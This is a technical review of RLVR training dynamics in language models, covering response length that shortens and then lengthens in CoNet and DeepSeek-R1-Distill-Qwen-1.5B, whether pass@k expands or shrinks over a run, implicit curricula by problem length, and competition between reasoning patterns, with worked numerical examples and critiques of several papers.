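CoNet (Concept Network Model) is a graph of 800 nodes that represent states in a chain of reasoning. Each node has 40 outgoing links with trainable probabilities. A problem is a pair of nodes, a question and its answer, and CoNet is trained on 128 problems at once. A rollout is a walk of at most 20 steps that starts at the question and succeeds if it reaches the answer. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, samples 128 walks per problem and updates the link probabilities.

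The second system is a Transformer with about 14,000 parameters that solves sliding puzzles by moving tiles into a target arrangement. Its solutions also shorten and then lengthen. It is a useful middle case because it is a real Transformer, but the team can measure its network of states only indirectly.

The third is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Hu and colleagues trained it with the DeepScaleR recipe, which Luo, Tan and colleagues had developed using about 40,000 competition problems. In the original run, the limit on response length rose from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. Hu and colleagues kept it at 8,192 throughout, so a higher limit can't explain why their model's answers grew longer, though it may explain the jump in R1-Zero.

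The boundary is less precise than the V-shaped curve suggests. In CoNet, the number of separate solution clusters peaks around step 20, but the paper puts the start of slow learning at step 50. In the language model, the turn comes at roughly step 100, but the team smoothed those curves over 60 steps, so the true minimum could be somewhat earlier or later.

Accuracy alone gives little reason to divide the language model's run into two phases. On a sample of 512 training problems, pass@1 rose from 43.7% to 50.2% by step 100 and to 59.6% by step 1,800. It gained 6.5 points in the first 100 steps and 2.3 in the next 100, then about 1.0 per 100 steps up to step 600, 0.4 up to step 1,000 and 0.2 after that. A single process that gradually slows down would produce similar numbers. The switch from shorter to longer responses is better evidence of two phases, because a slowdown doesn't explain why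 responses would start to grow.

### How joining paths can lengthen them

Walks in CoNet shorten at first because training repeatedly samples and rewards the same short routes. If all 40 links from each node are about equally likely at the start, a walk reaches a given answer within 20 steps roughly 2.5% of the time, so about three of the 128 walks for each problem succeed, after ten steps on average. A walk follows a particular two-step route once in 1,600 attempts, but a particular five-step route only once in about 100 million. A short route to the answer is therefore rewarded far more often than a long one, and each reward makes it more likely to be followed again. This produces short, separate solutions, which Hu and colleagues call skill islands.

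These solutions then interfere with each other. In CoNet, the next step depends only on the current node, not on the question the walk started from. If two solutions pass through the same node but must leave it by different exits, raising the probability of one exit lowers that of the other. The team calls this frustration, a term from physics.

Resolving such a conflict can make routes longer, as a small invented graph shows. The graph has two questions (Q1 and Q2), their answers (A1 and A2) and a shared node M. Both questions lead to M, M leads to A1 or A2, and A1 leads to A2.

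| Choice at M | First problem | Second problem | Success rate | Average length of correct walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A2 | Never solved | 2 steps | 50% | 2.0 |
| A1 or A2 equally often | 2 steps, solved half the time | 2 or 3 steps | 75% | 2.33 |
| Always A1 | 2 steps | 3 steps | 100% | 2.5 |

The best policy has the longest average walk, even though the reward doesn't favour long walks. Walks from Q2 have to detour through A1 because the policy can solve both problems only if it always takes the same exit from M. Without the link from A1 to A2, no choice at M would raise the success rate above 50%.

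On a larger scale, Hu and colleagues describe an inverse tree, in which many paths merge and each node has one exit that is usually taken. In CoNet, a large connected tree is forming by step 50 and has absorbed most of the remaining disconnected pieces by step 800. Correct paths tend to get longer over the same period. Since CoNet has no planning phrases, this shows that answers can lengthen without a change in style.

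It is unclear how far this explanation applies to a language model. CoNet's graph has only 800 nodes, and 1,600 different two-step routes start at each one, so shortcuts are plentiful. Its routes get long because the next step from M doesn't depend on which question is being answered. A language model still has the question in its context, so it can go from M to A1 for one problem and to A2 for another. Problems can still interfere with each other because they share parameters, but there is no obvious reason for that interference to force detours. Hu and colleagues discuss the model's memory of earlier text mainly as a source of self-correction, which they treat as occasional loops on a largely tree-like network.

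Researchers also can't simply look for the tree in a language model. Earlier work built graphs by clustering a model's internal states, but Hu and colleagues object that the result depends on the dataset, the layer and how the text is divided. Similar states may also change their meaning during training. Hu and colleagues describe a full map of a model's reasoning network as a long-term goal.

### The average of two links per node

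The paper's central hypothesis is that nodes in the network average about two links each, counting incoming and outgoing ones. In CoNet the average settles close to two and stays there, which Hu and colleagues present as direct quantitative support for the hypothesis.

However, this number follows from how they define the network. They keep only links with a probability above 0.95. The probabilities of a node's outgoing links add up to 1, so at most one of them can exceed 0.95. A connected network of n nodes therefore has at most n links, and it needs at least n − 1 to be connected. Each link counts once at each end, so

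2 − 2/n ≤ average links per node ≤ 2

For a network of 100 nodes, the average must lie between 1.98 and 2, whether training has built an efficient tree or a useless one. The value of two therefore adds no information, but the growth of the largest cluster is a real finding because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

An average of two links per node doesn't imply long routes either. A star, in which 99 nodes link directly to one centre, has the same average as a chain of 100 nodes, but its nodes are at most two links apart, compared with up to 99 in the chain. The lengthening must come from the shape of the tree and the positions of the questions and answers on it.

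### Newly solved problems and longer averages

The average length of correct answers can also rise because the model starts solving problems that need longer answers. Suppose easy problems take 2,000 tokens and hard ones 6,000. If 90% of correct answers are to easy problems, the average is 2,400. If that share falls to 75%, the average rises to 3,000, even though neither kind of answer has become longer.

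Hu and colleagues reject a switch to harder problems as the cause of the lengthening in CoNet because the set of problems is fixed. But the set of solved problems still changes, and by their own account, newly mastered problems attach to the tree through additional segments, which would give them longer routes than the earlier ones.

Tracking answer lengths on the same problems over training would distinguish the two explanations, and it would require only stored rollouts. In the five-node example, Q2's route grows from two steps to three even though the walk could already solve it. If something similar happens in a language model, its answers to problems it already solves at the bottom of the V should later get longer. If only the mix of solved problems changes, those answers should stay about the same length.

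### A supervised step early and late

An intervention can provide better evidence of a boundary between phases than a curve, because the same treatment should have a similar effect at two steps unless something relevant about the model has changed in between. If brief supervised fine-tuning helped at step 100 but did serious damage at step 600, that would suggest the model had changed, even if every curve were smooth.

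Hu and colleagues predicted this result. At the turning point, the islands have not yet joined into a fixed tree, so the model should tolerate a disturbance and might escape poor routes. After the tree has formed, fine-tuning could break a link that many solutions share. They call the version with early fine-tuning Annealed-RLVR, after heating a metal and letting it cool slowly.

For the early version, the team paused reinforcement learning at step 100 and sampled 8 to 60 rollouts for every training problem. They fine-tuned the language model on its own correct answers to problems it solved less than 10% of the time, then resumed reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 on the training sample was 50.0%, about the same as the 50.2% without fine-tuning. In the late version, fine-tuning at step 600 made performance drop sharply, but it recovered quickly once reinforcement learning resumed.

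These results match the prediction, but the two treatments were quite different.

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the language model | 100 | 600 |
| Solutions used for fine-tuning | 3,933 | 798 |
| Who wrote them | The model at step 100 | The starting model and the models at steps 100 and 600 |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |
| Minimum link probability in CoNet | 0.1 | 0.5 |

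The late version covered only problems that the step-600 model had failed 40 times in a row, so most of the solutions probably came from older versions of the model. Training on those solutions would move the model back towards an earlier policy, and the higher learning rate would strengthen this effect.

The same problem affects CoNet, where fine-tuning takes a correct path and raises any unlikely link on it to a minimum probability. Suppose a node's usual exit has a probability of 0.96 and the path uses another exit with a probability of 0.01. Raising that exit to 0.1 lowers the usual one to about 0.87, while raising it to 0.5 lowers the usual one to about 0.48. A solution that depends on the usual exit at three such nodes works 88% of the time before fine-tuning, 66% after it with a minimum of 0.1, and 11% with a minimum of 0.5. A higher minimum could therefore do far more damage even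 if fine-tuning is applied at the same step.

Hu and colleagues interpret the quick recovery as the repair of a few broken links, with the underlying knowledge intact. They can observe this repair in CoNet. In the language model, the quick recovery could just mean that two passes over 798 solutions made a small change that further training easily reversed. Easy repair may not be typical, since the survey by Hu and colleagues cites work in which reinforcement learning recovered only part of the performance lost to fine-tuning on unfamiliar problems.

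The early intervention had lasting benefits, mostly when the model got many attempts. The scores below are percentages at step 1,800, with the starting model's scores for comparison.

| Test | Attempts per problem | Starting model | Plain run | With the early step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 1 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Training sample | 128 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Minerva | 1 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
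| Minerva | 128 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 1 | 20.1 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 64 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 67.7 |

The intervention makes almost no difference with a single attempt but adds 1.5 to 3.4 points with many. The AIME gain is less than one problem out of 60. The paper's standard errors are small, but they cover only variation from sampling answers, not variation between training runs.

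The gain may have little to do with the turning point. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* that supervised fine-tuning widens the range of reasoning paths while reinforcement learning narrows it. If so, fine-tuning on rare correct answers might improve the scores with many attempts at any point in the run. Applying the early recipe unchanged at steps 20, 100, 300 and 600 would test this. If there is a boundary near step 100, the benefit should drop fairly suddenly after that point, whereas a steady decline would suggest that the model becomes fragile gradually.

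The early step also took more compute than Hu and colleagues imply when they call the extra compute much smaller than that of the full run of about 1,700 steps. It sampled eight rollouts for each of about 40,000 problems and 52 more for each of about 10,000 of them, or about 840,000 in total. The model's release page, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, lists a batch size of 1,024 rollouts per training step for the first stage, so this is as much sampling as about 820 steps of ordinary training. Still, another 820 steps would probably not have closed the gap on the training sample, because the plain run's score with 128 attempts had barely moved since step 200.

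The paper also places the boundary at the turning point because the model's ability to find varied correct solutions peaks there. The scores support this on Minerva, where the plain run's pass@128 was 68.8% at step 100 and 69.8% at step 200 before it declined. But on AIME, pass@64 rose from 62.4% at step 100 to 66.2% at step 1,800.

### Runs without a V

Hu and colleagues also trained the language model on a single problem. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, and correct answers only got shorter. CoNet showed the same pattern when trained on one question and answer. These results fit the theory and the rival explanation equally well, because with only one problem there is no competition between problems and no shift to harder ones.

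In CoNet, the V appears only when there are many problems but far more nodes. With too few problems, the paths don't compete, and with too many, conflicting updates prevent a tree from forming. Nobody knows how many "nodes" a language model has, so this condition can't predict which training sets will produce a V.

The starting policy matters too. CoNet begins with random walks and the distilled model had learned from R1's long solutions, so both had a lot of room to shorten their responses. Base models often start with much shorter answers. Responses grew steadily in R1-Zero and also grew in nearly all the base models that Zeng and colleagues trained. Those curves average all responses, so the length of correct responses could still have fallen and then risen. Even so, the curves are hard to reconcile with the survey's two-stage description, which suggests that shortening is a normal first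 phase.

Responses can also shorten early in training for reasons unrelated to efficient problem solving. The model that Xin and colleagues trained only for format also wrote shorter responses at first, while it was learning not to repeat itself. A distilled model that rambles could shorten its answers in a similar way.

The length limit may also contribute to the initial shortening. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 28.8% on AIME 2024 in the evaluation by Luo and colleagues, but it started from 22.9% in the first stage of DeepScaleR training, which had an 8,000-token limit. The score was probably lower because the limit cut off some answers. If so, early training would reward the model for fitting its answers within the limit.

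The limit's effect on the V-shaped length curve is hard to predict because the plotted average includes only correct answers. Suppose half of the model's sound solutions take 4,000 tokens and half take 10,000. Only the short ones fit within the limit, so the average is 4,000. If the model then shortens every solution by 30%, the short ones take 2,800 tokens and the long ones take 7,000. The long ones now fit, and the average rises to 4,900. The limit can make measured length rise even as every solution gets shorter. Repeating the run with a much higher limit from the first step would remove this effect.

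The division by response length in the original GRPO formula is a less likely cause of the whole V-shaped change in response length. Its bias towards short correct answers could help explain the early fall but works against the later rise. CoNet's update rule, as the paper gives it, has no such division and still produces a V. Training the language model with Dr. GRPO's correction would test this directly.

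Researchers can also shorten and then lengthen responses on purpose. *FastCuRL* (2025) changes the context length in stages so that training repeatedly compresses the model's reasoning and then extends it. The turning points in such a run come from the training schedule.

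## Which problems become solvable, and when

Yue and colleagues found that trained models can solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts, which started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems. Two later papers suggest that the answer depends on the stage of the run. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the set of solvable problems may shrink early and expand late. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) finds that newly solvable problems appear mostly early and that losses then outweigh these gains.

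The two orders cannot both hold in general. Neither paper has enough evidence to show that its order holds generally, and the case for a late expansion is the weaker of the two.

### Why rare good tokens might gain late

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. For a token v with probability π(v), advantage A(v) and learning rate η, Yao and colleagues derive the expected change in the logit from one update:

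expected change = η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)]

The sum runs over all other tokens u. If the advantage is the token's reward minus the average reward, and groups are large, the expression simplifies to η × π(v) × A(v). The update for a rare token is therefore small even when its advantage is high, because the model seldom samples it.

Their toy example has three tokens: a common one with a moderate reward, a rare one with a better reward, and a wrong one. The version below gives them rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0. It uses a learning rate of 4, much higher than theirs, so that the whole process fits into 13 updates.

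| Updates | Common token | Rare token | Wrong token | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 87% | 6% | 7% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| 13 | 30% | 67% | 3% | 0.82 |

In the first update, the advantages are +0.2 for the common token, +0.7 for the rare token and −0.3 for the third. The common token's logit rises by 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, while the rare token's rises by only 4 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.14, despite its larger advantage. By update 5, the average reward has reached 0.5, so the common token's reward is no longer above average. After that, its advantage is negative and the rare token overtakes it. Yao and colleagues call the two stages exploitation and exploration.

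The second stage requires the two good tokens to have different rewards. If both earn 1, as correct answers do in RLVR, the rare token falls from 5% to 3.8% after one update and 2.8% after two, and never recovers. Yao and colleagues address this in a footnote, saying that the importance ratio creates differences between positive rewards. But this ratio measures how far a token's probability has moved since the model sampled it, and there is no obvious reason it should keep favouring the better token.

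The rewards are more naturally read as success rates, meaning that half the solutions starting with the common token are correct, as are all those starting with the rare one. The mechanism then works, but the model already solves the problem in 30% of attempts at the start, so its pass@256 is practically 100% throughout. The late switch to the rare token raises pass@1 without making a new problem solvable. If only the rare token ever succeeded, there would be no rewarded common token to saturate first, and the rare token's probability would grow slowly from the beginning. The example therefore explains a late change of method better than a late expansion in the set of solvable problems.

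The survey by Hu and colleagues connects this theory with the two stages in response length and planning. But Yao and colleagues didn't measure planning phrases, so the link between a rare token and a new plan is only an analogy.

### The evidence for a late expansion

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems. They compared GRPO with GSPO, which applies the clip to whole responses instead of single tokens. They also tested versions of both, marked N, that use only the rollouts with negative advantages. Lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the probability of the alternatives, which should delay the loss of rare ones.

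The closest thing to a second stage appears in the token entropy on test problems, which in the Qwen runs fell and then rose under GSPO and both N versions but collapsed under GRPO. The theory should also apply to GRPO, the most common algorithm it covers. Yao and colleagues don't give a step at which exploration begins, and they report pass@k only for finished models, so their scores can show that a model solves more problems than before, but not that it learned to do so late in the run.

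| Pass@256 | Base | GRPO | GRPO-N | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen, AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Llama, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | not run |

GRPO-N's gain of six problems out of 30 on AIME 2025 is the best result for expansion. Llama did worse on all three competition sets under both GRPO and GRPO-N. On MATH-500, the largest test in the table, every version lost about 15 points.

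The MATH-500 scores look too low, however. After GRPO, the Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems within 256 attempts each, while Chen and colleagues report 77.5% with a single attempt each for the same base model, algorithm and training problems. A stricter answer extractor is a plausible cause, and it could also explain some of the apparent shrinkage.

### New problems early, losses throughout

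Chen and colleagues followed individual problems through a run, which is a much better way to find out when they become solvable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 140 steps, or about 20 epochs (passes through the training set), with 1,024 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. An otherwise standard run gave these averages on two harder tests, OlympiadBench and Minerva.

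| | Base model | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 26.5% | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 79.7% | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Nearly all the improvement in pass@1 came in the first five epochs. Pass@256 fell about as much in those five epochs as in the next fifteen, so it was already falling while pass@1 was improving.

Chen and colleagues then sorted 976 problems from these tests and AIME 2025 by whether the base model had solved them at least once in 256 attempts. It had solved 711 and failed on 265.

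| Of the 265 unsolved problems | Epoch 2 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 70 | 38 |
| Solved at least twice | 27 | 17 |
| Solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

By epoch 20, the model had gained 38 problems but lost 152 of the 711 that the base model could solve, for a net loss of 114. Of the 265 problems that the base model could not solve, 134 were solvable at one or more of six checkpoints, so comparing only the first and last models would miss most of the gains.

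Many of these gains may be luck. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem per attempt, it solves it at least once in 256 attempts 40% of the time. Two sets of 256 attempts from the same unchanged model would therefore show a failure followed by a success 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues calculate how likely it is that all c successes fall in the later set if the model's ability hasn't changed:

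P = C(256, c) / C(512, c)

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The probability is 50% for one success, about 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 problems gained at epoch 2, 43 have only one success, so they are weak evidence. Only three have five or more successes, and the count is still three at epoch 20. The early peak therefore consists mostly of problems the model can barely solve.

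The evidence for losses is stronger. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss of those 32. Sampling the base model a second time would directly estimate how many gains and losses to expect from noise alone.

The scoring rule could also have produced early gains. The paper's main results count a response as correct if any of its boxed answers is right, and under that rule the base model fails on about 211 of these problems rather than 265. The tracking probably used a stricter rule, so some of the 70 early gains could come from the model learning to present its answers properly. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain from short runs to this kind of learning.

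A second time series shows the same order and the same complication. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on the Countdown number puzzle and tested it on 150 problems.

| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 54.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% |

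Fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had a valid format, so the rise to step 50 may be mostly format learning. The later fall is harder to explain that way. The model solved the same 58 problems at step 50 and step 275, and its 38.5% score at step 275 is about 58 of 150 problems, so it evidently solved almost no problems at step 275 that it hadn't solved at step 50.

Zhou and Li also found that the model could still complete solutions that it no longer started on its own. When they supplied the first number and operation of a solution type it rarely used, its success rate with that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model may therefore still be able to solve a problem that drops out of pass@256 if something prompts it to start differently.

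### Updates restricted by success rate

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. If a problem has one correct rollout in eight, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, which is practically zero. Further updates on that problem can hardly improve its pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

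To test this, the team trained separate models, each using only problems with a given number of correct rollouts (0, 1, 4 or 8 out of eight) at each step. Training on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder tests. Training on problems with higher success rates tended to produce larger declines in pass@256.

The result fits the explanation, but the experiment varied the sign of the updates along with the problems' success rates. A problem with no correct rollouts provides only penalties, while one with eight provides only rewards. (Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from either, so these runs used an algorithm that can learn from both.) Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained on right and wrong rollouts separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, whose training recipe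 both teams largely followed. Training only on right rollouts lowered pass@256 on MATH from 96.9% to 91.2%, while training only on wrong ones left it at 96.9%. The sign of the updates could therefore explain much of what Chen and colleagues attribute to the problems' success rates. Penalising only the wrong rollouts on problems with four successes would help separate the two effects.

The model may still be able to solve a problem that has no correct rollouts. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing eight times in a row. An algorithm that Chen and colleagues based on their explanation puts most weight on such problems and ignores those with four or more successes. It mostly prevented losses in pass@256, which stayed within half a point of the base model's on three tests and rose by 10 points, or three problems, on AIME 2025.

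### Whether both orders can be right

Training length is the easiest way to reconcile the accounts. The 140 steps in the overtraining study might all belong to the first stage described by Yao and colleagues, and the overall fall in pass@256 fits that stage. The early gains on new problems don't fit it, unless most of them come from noise or formatting. Longer training doesn't guarantee an expansion. In *BroRL* (2025), a model had plateaued after 3,000 steps. With more steps of the same kind, its mathematics score peaked at 62.08 and then fell to 62.02, while training with more rollouts per problem raised it to 63.03. These scores aren't pass@256. Extra rollouts plausibly help because they make the model more likely to find a rare correct answer. If each rollout has a 0.2% chance of success, eight rollouts include a correct one 1.6% of the time, and 512 rollouts do so 64% of the time.

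Both orders can also appear in the same run on problems of different difficulty. In the language model whose answers shortened and then lengthened, scores with many attempts per problem fell late in training on Minerva but rose on the harder AIME problems. Harder problems don't always do better, though. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found in *RLVR vs. Distillation* that RLVR raised accuracy on easier questions but lowered it on the hardest ones.

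Some runs fit neither order. *PRISM* (2026) tracked programming problems that a model had failed in all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning, and the model's success rate on them rose steadily throughout the run. Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a problem was unsolvable, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. The evidence for a late gain is more convincing in the artificial grammar, where the trained model solved problems in 16 attempts that its base model rarely solved in 1,024.

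Which problems become solvable also depends on the algorithm. In Yao and colleagues' Qwen runs, GSPO and the penalty-only versions improved results on AIME 2025, while GRPO did not. Chen and colleagues tracked problems through a run that used rewards and penalties equally. A penalty-only run might keep making new problems solvable at a stage when a run like theirs is losing old ones.

Noise makes all these explanations hard to test on small benchmarks. Three teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same MATH problems and measured pass@256 on AIME 2025. Zhu and colleagues found a gain of one problem, Yao and colleagues found no change, and Chen and colleagues found a loss of two. Even their scores for the untrained model differ by two problems. A longer experiment could show whether a late expansion follows the early losses. It would train for several thousand steps, track a few hundred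 hard problems individually, and use a second sample from the base model as a control.

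## Theories in which problem difficulty and the starting model set the boundaries

Two theories suggest that the training problems and the base model, both chosen before a run begins, determine where the boundaries between its phases fall. In the implicit-curriculum theory, the model masters short problems first, and what it learns from them makes longer ones solvable. In the pattern-selection theory, a run is fast or slow depending on how often the base model already uses the best method. Experiments on pretrained models, mostly on arithmetic, support parts of both theories. Neither theory explains the shift from execution to planning, because both treat the model's ability to execute a step or a method as fixed.

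### How short problems make long ones solvable

In the earlier product of planning and execution, a model that gets each step right with probability q completes n steps with probability qⁿ. The table applies this formula to training problems of 5, 10 and 40 steps.

| q | 5 steps | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 13% |
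| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 67% |

When the model gets each step right with probability q = 0.8, only about one group of eight rollouts in a thousand contains a correct answer to a 40-step problem, so nearly all the learning comes from shorter problems. Training on those raises q, and at q = 0.95 about two-thirds of the groups for 40-step problems provide a signal. The model progresses from easy to hard problems even though the trainer mixes all the lengths from the first step. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit curriculum in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*.

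One theory describes a training set by its difficulty spectrum, the list of solution lengths it contains. The spectrum is smooth if each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before. Lengths of 5, 10 and 40 give ratios of 2 and 4, while 5 and 40 alone give a ratio of 8. The theory predicts steady progress when the spectrum is smooth. When the ratios are large, it predicts a long plateau after the model masters one length, then rapid improvement on the next.

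The table alone can't explain why a gap would matter so much. If the same q applied to every length, training on the 5-step problems would keep raising q until the model began solving the 40-step ones. In the theory, the signal from a problem of length L is proportional to q^L × (1 − q). At q = 0.95, including 10-step problems in the mix raises the average signal per problem by only about 11%.

Gaps matter more in the theory because each step is also harder in a longer problem. A problem consists of a starting state and a list of operations to apply in order. The model is a Transformer with one attention layer that can already apply any single operation, so it only has to learn which operation comes next. In a list of 40, the attention layer must pick out the right operation from 39 others, compared with 4 others in a list of 5.

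The next table uses the paper's formulas to show the effect in an invented case with 100 possible states. It sets a constant C to 5, where C is roughly the longest problem the model can learn without help from shorter ones. The attention ratio is the attention on the right operation divided by the attention on each wrong one.

| Attention ratio | 5-step problems solved | 10-step problems solved | 40-step problems solved |
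|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

At a ratio of 5, the model has mastered the 5-step problems, but the ratio has to rise several times higher before the model solves any 40-step ones. The 5-step problems do little to raise the ratio further, because the model rarely gets them wrong by then. At a ratio of 10, a 10-step problem provides about 80 times as much signal as a 5-step one, so the model would spend much longer on the plateau without the 10-step problems.

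Huang and colleagues measure a plateau from the point where the model solves 99% of problems of one length to the point where it solves 1% of the next. They prove how this time grows with the number of possible states, d. Leaving aside factors common to both cases, it is proportional to d^(C − 1) when the gaps are large. With a constant ratio R between lengths, it is at most proportional to

d^(C × R/(C + R) − 1)

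For C = 5, the exponent is 4 with large gaps, at most 1.2 with a ratio of 4, and at most 0.4 with a ratio of 2. But any fixed ratio counts as moderate once d is large enough, so a researcher can't use the proof to predict whether a gap from 5 to 40 will cause a plateau in a particular run.

The starting model matters too. If every problem is longer than about 2C steps, the untrained model succeeds only by chance and the learning signal is vanishingly small. Supervised fine-tuning that shows the model every intermediate state can teach it to solve problems beyond this limit.

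### Tests on lists of operations and multiplication

The team first tested a small model like the one in the theory, using 96 states. When they trained it on one problem length at a time, it mastered 5-step problems but made almost no progress on 15-step or 45-step ones. When they mixed all three lengths, it improved on the shorter problems first and then on the longer ones. When they mixed only 5-step and 35-step problems, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero. This result supports the predicted plateau, but the jump predicted to follow it did not occur. The order of the operations also made no difference in this test, although the theory assumes it matters.

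Huang and colleagues then used GRPO to train two pretrained language models to multiply N-digit numbers. (The ICML 2026 listing of their paper mentions only synthetic experiments, so these runs were probably added later.) Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on only 3-digit or only 4-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained on only 5-digit numbers. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base could learn from 4-, 5- or 6-digit numbers alone, and it generalized to numbers with up to nine digits.

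The team also trained both models on mixtures.

| Model | Digits in the mix with small gaps | Digits in the mix with large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

When the gaps were small, accuracy on problems with each number of digits rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous number did, and the model solved even the hardest problems some of the time. When the gaps were large, accuracy plateaued for a long time before the model progressed to the next level, and it never solved the hardest problems.

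The 1.5B model is the better comparison because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. Nine-digit problems make up a seventh of the first mixture and a third of the second, yet the model did better on them with the first mixture. In the 4B comparison, the mixtures differ in their hardest problems as well as their gaps. Multiplying two 18-digit numbers by hand takes 324 single-digit products, compared with 100 for two 10-digit numbers, and the model had to finish within 8,192 tokens, so it might have failed at 18 digits with any mixture.

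In all these tests, harder problems are just longer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems can also be hard because they need rarer skills, and that their theory doesn't cover planning or search.

### Competition between reasoning patterns

*On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) explains slow stretches differently. (This Chen is not the Chen of the overtraining study.) In this theory, a model first picks a reasoning pattern, such as starting with the largest numbers, and then carries it out. Each pattern has a fixed success rate, and training changes only how often the model picks it. A pattern's logit follows the rule that Yao and colleagues derived for tokens, where the pattern's advantage is its success rate minus overall accuracy.

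The example below uses invented success rates of 90%, 60% and 20% for three patterns. The model starts by picking them 5%, 70% and 25% of the time, and the learning rate is 4.

| Updates | Best pattern | Second-best pattern | Worst pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 70% | 25% | 52% |
| 5 | 5% | 89% | 6% | 59% |
| 10 | 6% | 90% | 4% | 60% |
| 15 | 9% | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| 20 | 25% | 72% | 3% | 66% |
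| 25 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 83% |

As in Yao and colleagues' three-token example, the common option gains first, and the rare but better option takes over only after accuracy passes the common option's success rate, which is 60% here. Chen and colleagues call the slow early period the entanglement stage.

A stronger model can skip that stage. If it starts by picking the patterns 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, its accuracy is 74%, already above the second-best pattern's 60%. It then uses the best pattern 80% of the time after two updates, compared with 25 updates from the weak start.

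Chen and colleagues prove that convergence is fast if initial accuracy exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best. For the slow case, they give an upper bound on when entanglement ends. This bound can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer, but the actual time can be much shorter. If the example is reduced to its two better patterns, the time until the model uses both equally often grows roughly in inverse proportion to the best pattern's initial share.

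The team compared the patterns that models used before and after reinforcement learning on three main kinds of task:

- Easy Countdown, a version of the Countdown puzzle that allows only addition and subtraction.
- Long Arithmetic, in which it works out a long expression with brackets. The number of lines in the solution defines the pattern.
- Variants of difficult MATH problems, such as counting the possible lengths of a triangle's third side.

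The trained models used the more successful patterns more often, but the success rate of each pattern stayed about the same only in some cases, which is weak support for a theory that assumes these rates never change. For MATH, Chen and colleagues compared the trained model from SimpleRL-Zoo with the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, although the trained model had started from the base version. Some of the differences may therefore come from instruction tuning.

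The team also compared QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. QwQ mostly used the patterns that were most accurate for the Instruct model, but the comparison covered only one question from each of four tasks.

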